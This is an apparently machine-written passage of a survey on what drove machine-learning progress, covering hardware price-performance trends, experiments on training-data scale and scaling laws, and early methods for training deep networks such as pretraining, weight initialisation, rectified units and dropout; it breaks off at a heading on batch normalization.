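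Jouppi and colleagues compared the energy efficiency of whole servers. The TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Intel server and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU server. The TPU's advantage rose to 41 to 83 times over Intel and 25 to 29 times over the GPU when they left out the power used by the host computer, which every accelerator needs. Google used energy as a stand-in for cost because it keeps the prices it pays for chips secret.

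The gain came from specialisation rather than smaller transistors, because the TPU and the K80 used the same generation of manufacturing technology and the Intel chip used a newer one. Specialisation was therefore a second way to keep improving chips after Dennard scaling ended.

Google was testing its own chip, however, and the conditions suited it. Users will not wait long for an answer, so one of the networks had to respond within 7 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. Under that limit, the GPU reached only 37 per cent of its maximum output, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. Google had also switched off a mode that makes the K80 faster but hotter. Training has no such deadlines, so it is hard to infer from these results how much a specialised chip would have helped researchers developing new networks.

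### Fewer bits per number

The TPU was fast partly because it used less precise arithmetic. Scientific programs usually store each number in 32 or 64 bits (zeros and ones). The TPU used 8, which allow only 256 values. If these values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart, so rounding a weight to the nearest one changes it by at most 0.004. Errors of that size usually do little harm in a network that adds up thousands of products. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit numbers with a decimal point.

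Training is more sensitive to rounding, which can erase a very small change to a weight. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. In one cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits used for each number doubles a chip's speed.

Lower-precision arithmetic made AI cheaper but made chip speeds harder to compare. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers is much less powerful than one that does as many on 32-bit numbers.

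### The dispute over Huang's law

At an Nvidia conference in 2018, Huang said that the company's GPUs were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have predicted a tenfold gain. This rate of improvement, a doubling every 1.1 years, became known as Huang's law. Huang took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months. With a doubling every two years, the expected gain would have been less than sixfold.

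He also gave the example of AlexNet, the network that revived the field in 2012. It had taken six days to train on two GPUs, and Nvidia's newest server could train it in 18 minutes. That is 480 times as fast, but the server had 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU was about 60-fold, some of it from better software.

Independent measurements give slower rates. Epoch AI collected prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of them never used for AI. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers had used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval was wide, and Epoch AI suspected that researchers had started buying better GPUs. It concluded that Huang's law strongly overstated the trend. Earlier estimates of the doubling time had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because they used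 fewer chips.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a narrower sample, the 102 GPUs that Nvidia had made for data centres up to 2025. They fitted exponential curves to the maximum speeds in Nvidia's specifications and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits, faster than Moore's law but slower than Huang's. They object that Huang's law compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with speeds at as few as 4 bits on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

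Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise studies that underestimate progress by separating tensor cores from a chip's other circuits. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, for example, treats tensor cores as an improvement on top of its main trend. Including them seems right for AI, since most of the work is matrix multiplication. But Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend has a mild form of the problem in Huang's law. GPUs made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those GPUs, and some of the growth is a one-time gain from adding 16-bit circuits.

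Most of the remaining disagreement disappears once price comes in, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also became more expensive.

| Measure | Source | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Huang's law | 1.1 years | 25-fold |
| 16-bit speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.4 years | 11-fold |
| 32-bit speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.7 years | 8-fold |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.0 years | 5.5-fold |
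| 32-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.5 years | 3.9-fold |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | Epoch AI | 2.5 years | 4.1-fold |

The last two rows agree closely even though the samples and periods differ. A doubling time of 2.5 years is much longer than the 1.6 years in Nordhaus's series, and it contradicts Kurzweil's expectation that the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

Moravec's hardware forecast, 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s, was nevertheless about right. In 2022 Nvidia launched a gaming card, the RTX 4090, that could perform at most 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars. The rest of the computer costs extra, and maximum speeds overstate a GPU's performance in practice, but the forecast was still remarkably close after 24 years. The likely reason is that the move from ordinary processors to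 GPUs brought a large one-time gain, which a study covering only GPUs leaves out. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is about 240 times the speed of that card. At 2.5 years per doubling, a card at the same price would reach it only in the early 2040s.

### Accelerators up to 2026

Price-performance has improved faster in the past few years. In a study of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the bits used for each number, so that a switch from 16 to 8 bits would not count as progress by itself. It also gave more weight to the chips that buyers spent the most on.

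Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the measured rate depends heavily on when one generation replaces another, the 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 36 to 66 per cent a year. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. The GB300 from 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast by the same measure, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

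Some past gains will be hard to repeat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, notes that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the length three times, which made chips about eight times as fast by the rough rule that each halving doubles speed.

Memory speed is another constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its main memory doubled only every 3.4 years. Over ten years, 16-bit arithmetic became about 127 times as fast, while memory became less than 8 times as fast. Google's engineers had already run into this problem with the first TPU, where four of the six networks spent much of their time waiting for weights to load.

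The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That is faster than Koomey's rate for computers after 2000, though lower precision again accounts for some of the improvement. Individual chips still use more power than before. Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

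### How much hardware, and what it did

All these studies describe one chip, or one dollar's worth of chips, and don't count how many chips anyone bought. Researchers can also get more computation by connecting more machines, which *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with GPUs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. The computation used to train leading language models grew even faster, partly because companies trained them for longer.

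Prices and maximum speeds are also imperfect guides to what computation costs in practice. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes only about 40 per cent of the power used in AI data centres to GPUs. Chips can also run far below their maximum speed. The first TPU averaged 21 trillion operations a second on Google's six networks, less than a quarter of its rated 92 trillion.

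Operations per second can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The capacity to run agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic.

The gap between the price of arithmetic and the price of a useful result is wider still. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model fell by a factor of five to ten a year. A 50 percent annual improvement in the price-performance of chips can explain only a small part of that decline.

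## Experiments on the amount of training data

By 2009 GPUs had made much larger networks practical, but researchers in most fields had too few examples to make such networks worth training. Over the next decade and a half, they got these examples from the web. Several groups measured how much the extra data helped by training the same programs on ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much. Accuracy nearly always kept rising, but each gain took much more data than the one before.

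### Where the data came from

IBM's speech researchers used 100 million words of text in the 1980s. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) reported that hundreds of billions of words were by then readily available online. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, 10,000 times as much text as IBM had. People had written the pages for other reasons, so the text cost researchers almost nothing.

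Users also uploaded pictures and videos. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates of more than 3 billion photos on Flickr and a similar number of video clips on YouTube. Cheap storage mattered more for pictures than for text. A gigabyte of hard disk cost roughly $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010. A trillion words take up about 6,000 gigabytes, so the disks to hold them would have cost $60,000 in 2000, which a large company could easily afford. The disks for three billion one-megabyte photos would have cost $30 million in 2000 but only $300,000 in 2010.

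Labels were harder to find. Some tasks come with labels because people already do them and publish the results. The United Nations, for example, issues its proceedings in six languages, which gives a translation program both the text and its translation. But few people who post a photo of a dog name the breed. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and researchers could then buy labels by the million.

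### How ImageNet was built

Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet in 2007, when she moved to Princeton. She had read an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of objects, and she wanted pictures of all of them. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, the team searched several image search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures on average. Only about one in ten search results matched the category, so people had to check them. Li had planned to hire students, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. The team instead used online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the work took about two years.

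Workers on Mechanical Turk make mistakes, and some categories are harder than others. Deng and colleagues therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category and used the sample to calculate how much to trust later votes. If two people agreed that a picture showed a cat, the chance that it did was 97 per cent. For a Burmese cat, the chance was only 83 per cent, so the program collected more votes. A separate group later checked 80 categories and found 99.7 per cent of the pictures correct. ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories when the team described it in 2009, and eventually grew to 14 million in nearly 22,000.

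Many of Li's colleagues thought the project was a mistake. Understanding AI quotes a mentor who told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", and reports that many people doubted the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. ImageNet was presented at the 2009 conference as a poster rather than a talk. For a while the doubters seemed right, because the winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, barely improved on earlier work. Then in 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin.

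An experiment in the ImageNet paper helps explain the delay. Deng and colleagues tested two simple methods of recognising 16 kinds of animals by finding similar pictures in the collection. One shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, and the other compared details of the full-size pictures. The second method did worse when it was limited to 100 pictures per category, so more data did help, but it still beat the first method, which could use the whole collection. A large dataset was much more useful to a method that could use the detail in the pictures.

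### Words and translations

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before trying to invent a better algorithm, they tested how existing ones performed with much more training text. Their task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". No one had to label the training data by hand, because edited text nearly always contains the right word.

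Researchers trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, using from one million to one billion words of text. The largest amount was a thousand times what anyone had used for this problem before. They tested the methods on *Wall Street Journal* articles kept out of the training text, and all four were still improving at a billion words. Increasing the text from a million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent on "then" and "than", and from 18.2 to 9.8 per cent on "among" and "between", a harder choice.

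Banko and Brill suggested that the field should spend less effort comparing methods on small datasets and more on building large ones. Their second reason, besides the rising curves, was that letting three of the methods vote improved accuracy when there was little training text but reduced it on the largest training sets. A refinement that works on a million words may therefore be useless on a billion. However, they studied only ten sets of confusable words, and very few tasks have free labels.

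Machine translation was a much harder test. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed a bar chart of translation quality rising steadily with the amount of training text. The last bar was for a system trained on more than a trillion words. According to the paper, established academics panicked about their grant applications and doctoral students despaired of their dissertations. One of its authors attended the talk, but was recalling it 18 years later. The reaction is an early example of researchers' alarm at how fast a system trained on so much data had advanced, although they feared for their careers and not for human control of machines.

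Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, described the language model Google used for translation. It was a table of word sequences, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), with no neural network. It scored possible translations by how closely they resembled real English. To score "wheelbarrow" after "the red", the program divided the number of times "the red wheelbarrow" occurred in the training text by the number of times "the red" occurred. If the three-word sequence never occurred, the program dropped the first word, scored "wheelbarrow" after "red" instead, and multiplied the result by a fixed penalty.

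The researchers named this shortcut Stupid Backoff. Its scores are not true probabilities, but in a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain that not having to turn them into probabilities makes it easier to divide the work among many machines. As the training text grew, the shortcut came close to the quality of the best elaborate method. According to Saphra and colleagues, each doubling of the data raised the translation score by the same amount. The score was based on the word sequences that a translation shared with a human one, so it may have overrated systems that worked by stringing phrases together.

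### The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira drew a general argument from such results. They argued that human language is too irregular for elegant theories and that researchers should learn from the web instead. They advised choosing tasks for which people already produce examples, since labeling data by hand is slow and expensive. One project had spent $10,000 a page translating a chemistry textbook into formal logic, which would be far too expensive for the web's trillion pages.

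Their more controversial advice was to memorise. In their experience, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. The number of possible sentences is infinite, but people care about only a limited number of distinctions, so a billion examples may cover nearly everything a program will meet. They gave the example of a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did poorly with thousands of photos to choose from and quite well with millions. The Noisy Channel's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) lists a week of commentary on the article and remarks on the vitriol of one response.

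The comparison leaves out an obvious case, an elaborate model trained on a lot of data. Deep neural networks were such models, and they replaced Google's phrase tables in the following decade. Halevy and colleagues were right that data would matter more than hand-written rules. They also advised learning from unlabelled text, as companies now do when they train language models. But they were wrong to expect memorised phrases to remain better than models that discover general patterns.

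### Three hundred million images

By 2017 vision researchers had much faster GPUs and much deeper networks than in 2012, but most still trained them on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) instead used 300 million pictures that Google had labelled automatically from web pages and user behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

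Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures, then trained each version further on other tasks, such as finding and outlining objects. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of pictures roughly tripled. An earlier study with 100 million Flickr photos had found that the gains levelled off. Sun and colleagues thought its networks had been too small, and their own results support this. Training on all 300 million pictures raised a 152-layer network's score on one object-finding test by about 3 points, but a 50-layer network's score by less than 2.

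The gains were modest for so much data. On a version of the same test, the 101-layer network scored 34.3 out of 100 after training on ImageNet and 36.7 after training on the 300 million pictures, about 250 times as many. Sun and colleagues believed that these results understated the value of data, because they had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images. One run took two months on 50 GPUs, so they could not search for better settings.

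Some of the improvement that Sun and colleagues credited to data probably came from computation. Every version of the network made four passes through its pictures, so the version with 300 million pictures trained for 30 times as long as the one with 10 million. Longer training helped even without new pictures. The network scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the full collection and 36.8 after four.

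### The power law

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu designed a cleaner experiment in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They divided large datasets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best network size for each portion. They did this for translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time in all.

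Over most of the range, the error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplied the error by the same fraction. The formula is error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*), where *m* is the number of training examples, *a* is a constant and *b* sets how steeply the error falls. The measured values of *b* ran from about 0.07 to 0.35. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the error to 20 per cent of its original value when *b* is 0.35, and to 72 per cent when *b* is 0.07. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at the higher value and about 20,000 times as much at the lower one.

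| Task | Exponent | Error left after 100 times more data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 24% | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 25% | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 55% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 65% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 74% | 39,000 times |

The last two columns assume that the power law continues, which is a large assumption for some tasks. The image networks did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, and the largest training set had 800, so the power law held over only about a 32-fold range. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some examples have wrong labels and some questions have no certain answer, but they did not see this happen on any real task.

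The errors are also not quite comparable. The same image networks had an exponent of 0.309 when only their first guess counted and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right. For language, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. No model can reduce that error to zero, because people could often have written several different words. Some of the apparent difficulty of language therefore comes from how the error is measured.

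Changing the method moved a curve up or down but did not change its slope. Two different kinds of network for predicting words had the same exponent to within about 1 per cent. An improvement in method can therefore be expressed as an equivalent increase in data. For predicting characters, a better rule for updating the weights lowered the error by about 5 per cent, which is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text. In speech recognition, a 5 per cent improvement would be equivalent to only 1.2 times as much data, because the curve is steeper and adding data lowers the error faster.

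Small networks also stopped benefiting from more data early. A speech network with 1.7 million weights levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million weights at about 860 hours. However, the best network size grew more slowly than the amount of data. With ten times as much text, the best word-predicting network was only about five times as large.

Sun and colleagues had described their gains as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Hestness and colleagues found this curious, but a logarithmic trend and a power law are hard to tell apart over a short range, and Sun and colleagues had only four dataset sizes. If the error starts at 40 per cent and follows a power law with an exponent of 0.07, successive doublings lower it to 38.1, 36.3 and 34.6 per cent, which is nearly a straight line. The difference matters for long forecasts,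 because a logarithmic trend would eventually push accuracy above 100 per cent.

The power law also changed what companies could plan for. Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in network design "often depend on unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can buy data and computers. A company with a measured curve could estimate in advance the cost of reducing error, but not what a system with lower error would be able to do.

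### From Kaplan to Hoffmann

In these experiments, researchers adjusted the size of the network to suit the data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, a 2019 study, used the same kind of curve to project how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy, and found that language would need the most. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) varied network size and the amount of data together. Developers of large language models had a related problem, because they had to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text.

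For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that error followed power laws in model size, data and training compute, and concluded that most additional compute should go into a larger model. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should make the model about 150 times as large but use only about 6.5 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

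Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With a thousand times the training compute, a model should be about 32 times as large and be trained on about 32 times as much text. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It used about as much training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions on a broad academic benchmark correctly, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

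Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error on the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should have. This explanation was probably wrong or at least incomplete. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it mainly to other choices, such as leaving out the computation in the network's last layer and using a warm-up period that was too long for small models. After correcting these small errors, which had skewed Kaplan's advice for large models, they got Hoffmann's answer.

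Hoffmann's formula also included a floor below which the error cannot fall. The exponent for data, measured from that floor, was about 0.28, compared with Kaplan's 0.095. Adding text therefore reduced the error above the floor much faster than the earlier exponents for language had suggested.

### Will the data run out?

If a model needs 20 tokens per weight, the supply of text could limit how large a model developers can train. In the 2022 paper *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

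A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. If model size grows in proportion to data, training on 20 times as much text takes 400 times the compute. Training compute has grown about four- to fivefold a year in recent years, and at that rate developers would use the whole stock in about four years, around 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use it up sooner.

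Training data has long been scarce for many purposes. Saphra and colleagues point out that machine translation was still impossible in 2023 for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because there was too little text to learn from. Privacy law also makes most medical records unavailable for training.

One reply to the 2024 forecast is that models can be trained on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, though further repetition soon loses its value. But the forecast's figure of 300 trillion already allows for repetition, so this reply does little to weaken it. Video, images and private documents would add a great deal of material, but how much they would improve a model's command of language is uncertain.

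The more promising reply is that models can produce their own training data. Banko and Brill tried a simple version in 2001. They trained ten versions of a program on a million words of correct text, had them label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. In choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent with about 100 million additional words, but fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. When they kept a single program's labels without checking for agreement, accuracy at 500 million words fell to 76 per cent. Correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8 per cent.

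Generated data is only as good as the method used to check it. Agreement among similar models is a weak check because they tend to make the same mistakes. Mathematics and programming allow a much stronger check, since a computer can verify a proof or run a program against tests. Developers can have a model attempt such problems many times and train it on the successful attempts, without more human text. This is much harder for history, law or advice, where no program can reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

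## Experiments on methods for training deep networks

More computing power and data help only if researchers can train a network large enough to use them. Until about 2006, networks with many layers usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues note in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that researchers seldom reported this because it was a negative result. Hinton later blamed bad starting weights and the wrong activation function. Between 2006 and 2017, researchers tested both explanations and several other ideas. The network that revived the field in the 2012 ImageNet contest had eight layers, and by 2015 the deepest network in that contest had 152.

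### The vanishing gradient

Many early networks used the sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)). For a total of 0, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, its maximum. For a total of 4, the output is 0.98 and the slope is only about 0.02. Researchers call a unit saturated when it is on the flat part of the curve.

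At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by both the weight and this slope. If every weight is 1 and every unit is at the steepest point of its curve, ten layers multiply the signal by 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth. With weights of 0.5, the signal shrinks to about a billionth. The first layers then hardly learn, even though all the later layers depend on their output. This is the vanishing gradient problem (the gradient is the list of the error's slopes for all the weights), which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991.

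Larger weights can offset small slopes, and a weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25. But large weights also produce large totals, which push units onto the flat part of the curve. The signal can also grow out of control. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, ten layers make it about 58 times as large. In the course slides *Parameter initialization*, Fleuret attributes vanishing gradients to badly scaled weights and saturated units.

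### Pretraining one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided the problem by training each layer separately, so that no error signal had to cross the other layers. A layer first learned to model the pictures without using labels for what they showed. The program computed which hidden units a picture switched on, reconstructed the picture from those units, and computed the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It then compared how often a pixel and a hidden unit were on together for real pictures and for reconstructions. If they were on together for 60 per cent of real pictures but 40 per cent of reconstructions, the program increased the weight between them in proportion to the difference.

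After training a layer for 30 passes through the pictures, the program froze it and used its outputs as the data for the next layer. Only the top layer received the labels. A slower procedure then adjusted all the layers together.

They tested this on MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. Its error rate was 2.49 per cent after the layer-by-layer stage and 1.25 per cent after about a week of total training. A support vector machine had achieved 1.4 per cent, and the best comparable network trained by backpropagation had achieved 1.51 per cent.

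The lead over the support vector machine was 15 pictures out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. When the researchers left the network running for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12 and 1.31 per cent. The comparison also covered only programs that ignored how the pixels were arranged. Convolutional networks use the arrangement by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so they have far fewer weights to learn. LeCun's convolutional network, trained by ordinary backpropagation, had already reached an error rate of 0.95 per cent, and Simard and colleagues had reached 0.4 per cent by adding distorted copies of the pictures.

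Pretraining helped unevenly on other data. Bengio and colleagues tried to predict the next month's return on cotton futures. A deep network without pretraining was wrong 43.0 per cent of the time, and the original form of pretraining raised the error rate to 45.0 per cent. A version suited to continuous numbers rather than on-or-off pixels lowered it to 35.8 per cent, and using some of the labels in the first stage lowered it further to 31.4 per cent. Even the best version made almost no difference on a second small dataset, about abalone.

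Pretraining persuaded researchers to return to deep networks, and Raina and colleagues ran it on GPUs in 2009. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether it was necessary. They used plain backpropagation to train a network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights on the same model of graphics card as Raina and colleagues. They distorted every training picture differently on each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best method that used pretraining.

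A difference of four digits means little in itself, but it was surprising that such an old method could match the best ones. Training took 114 hours on the graphics card and would have taken roughly six months on an ordinary processor, since the card was about 40 times as fast. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) then reported that groups of GPU-trained networks beat all earlier published methods on these digits.

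Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than better algorithms. Their experiment supports this for handwritten digits, but they had also replaced the sigmoid with an activation function whose slope was as high as 1.14, so the signal did not have to shrink at every layer.

### Better starting weights

*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) examined what happened inside networks as they learned. In sigmoid networks, the top hidden layer saturated almost immediately. It slowly recovered in networks with four hidden layers but never recovered in those with five.

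They then worked out how large the starting weights should be. When a unit adds up *n* inputs with random weights, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of its total is *n* times the variance of the weights times the variance of the inputs. The same arithmetic applies to the error signal as it passes back through the network. To keep the signal the same size, *n* times the variance of the weights should equal 1.

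Researchers commonly drew starting weights uniformly between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, which gives a variance of 1/(3*n*). Each layer then cut the variance of the signal to a third, and ten layers made the signal about 240 times smaller. For layers of equal size, the new rule widened the range by a factor of √3. With 1,000 units per layer, the limits moved from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

The calculation assumes that units start near the middle of a curve whose slope there is 1. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which resembles the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1, has this slope at its middle. Real layers did slightly worse than the theory predicted. On average, a layer scaled small changes by about 0.5 under the old rule and about 0.8 under the new one.

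Glorot and Bengio tested tanh networks with five hidden layers on four image datasets. One contained artificial images of overlapping triangles, parallelograms and ellipses.

| Pictures | Error with old starting weights | Error with new starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| MNIST digits | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 55.9% | 52.92% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 70.58% | 68.57% |

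The new starting weights removed over 40 per cent of the errors on the shapes but 7 per cent on the digits, so a researcher who tried only digits might have concluded that starting weights hardly mattered.

The measurements also complicated the usual account of vanishing gradients. Under the old rule, the error signal shrank as it passed back through the network, but the slopes for the weights were about the same size in every layer. A weight's slope is the error signal multiplied by the weight's input, and the inputs were largest in the early layers, where the signal was smallest. Glorot and Bengio wrote that many of their observations remained unexplained.

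### Rectified linear units

A simpler way to preserve the signal is to change the curve. A rectified linear unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The curve's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the curve does not weaken a signal passing back through units that are on, however many layers it crosses. A unit that is off passes back nothing, but the network can learn as long as some units in each layer are on.

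In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) compared rectifier units with tanh units, with and without pretraining. The networks had three hidden layers, except those trained on pictures of toys, which had two.

| Pictures | Number for training | Tanh, no pretraining | Tanh, pretrained | Rectified, no pretraining | Rectified, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
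| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 233,000 | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |
| Distorted letters and digits | 82 million | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |

With rectified units, pretraining still helped on the two small datasets but not on the two large ones. This is the best evidence of why researchers dropped it. Pretraining had substituted for labelled data and a suitable activation function, and by 2011 both were available.

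### Dropout

Dropout addresses overfitting, the tendency of large networks to fit the quirks of their training examples. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off a random half of the hidden units for each training example, so a unit could not rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes.

During testing, all the units are present, so the program halves the weights leading out of them. For example, a unit might receive an output of 1 from each of four units, through weights of 0.5. During training, about two of the four are present at a time, so its total input averages 1. During testing, all four are present with weights of 0.25, so the total is still 1. Halving the weights approximates averaging over an enormous number of networks that share their weights.

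On MNIST, dropout reduced the errors of an ordinary network from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when the program also dropped a fifth of the pixels. It reduced a pretrained network's errors from 118 to 92. It also lowered the error rate from 22.7 to 19.7 per cent on a speech benchmark, and from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent on a set of ImageNet pictures, where the previous record was 45.7 per cent. The gain was smaller for sorting news articles by subject, where the error rate fell from 31.05 to 29.62 per cent.

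Some of these gains are probably overstated. For the speech and photo benchmarks, Hinton and colleagues chose the network layout that worked best with dropout, then tested that layout with and without dropout. A different layout might have done better without dropout. The method still spread quickly, and the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest used it with rectified units.

### Batch normalization

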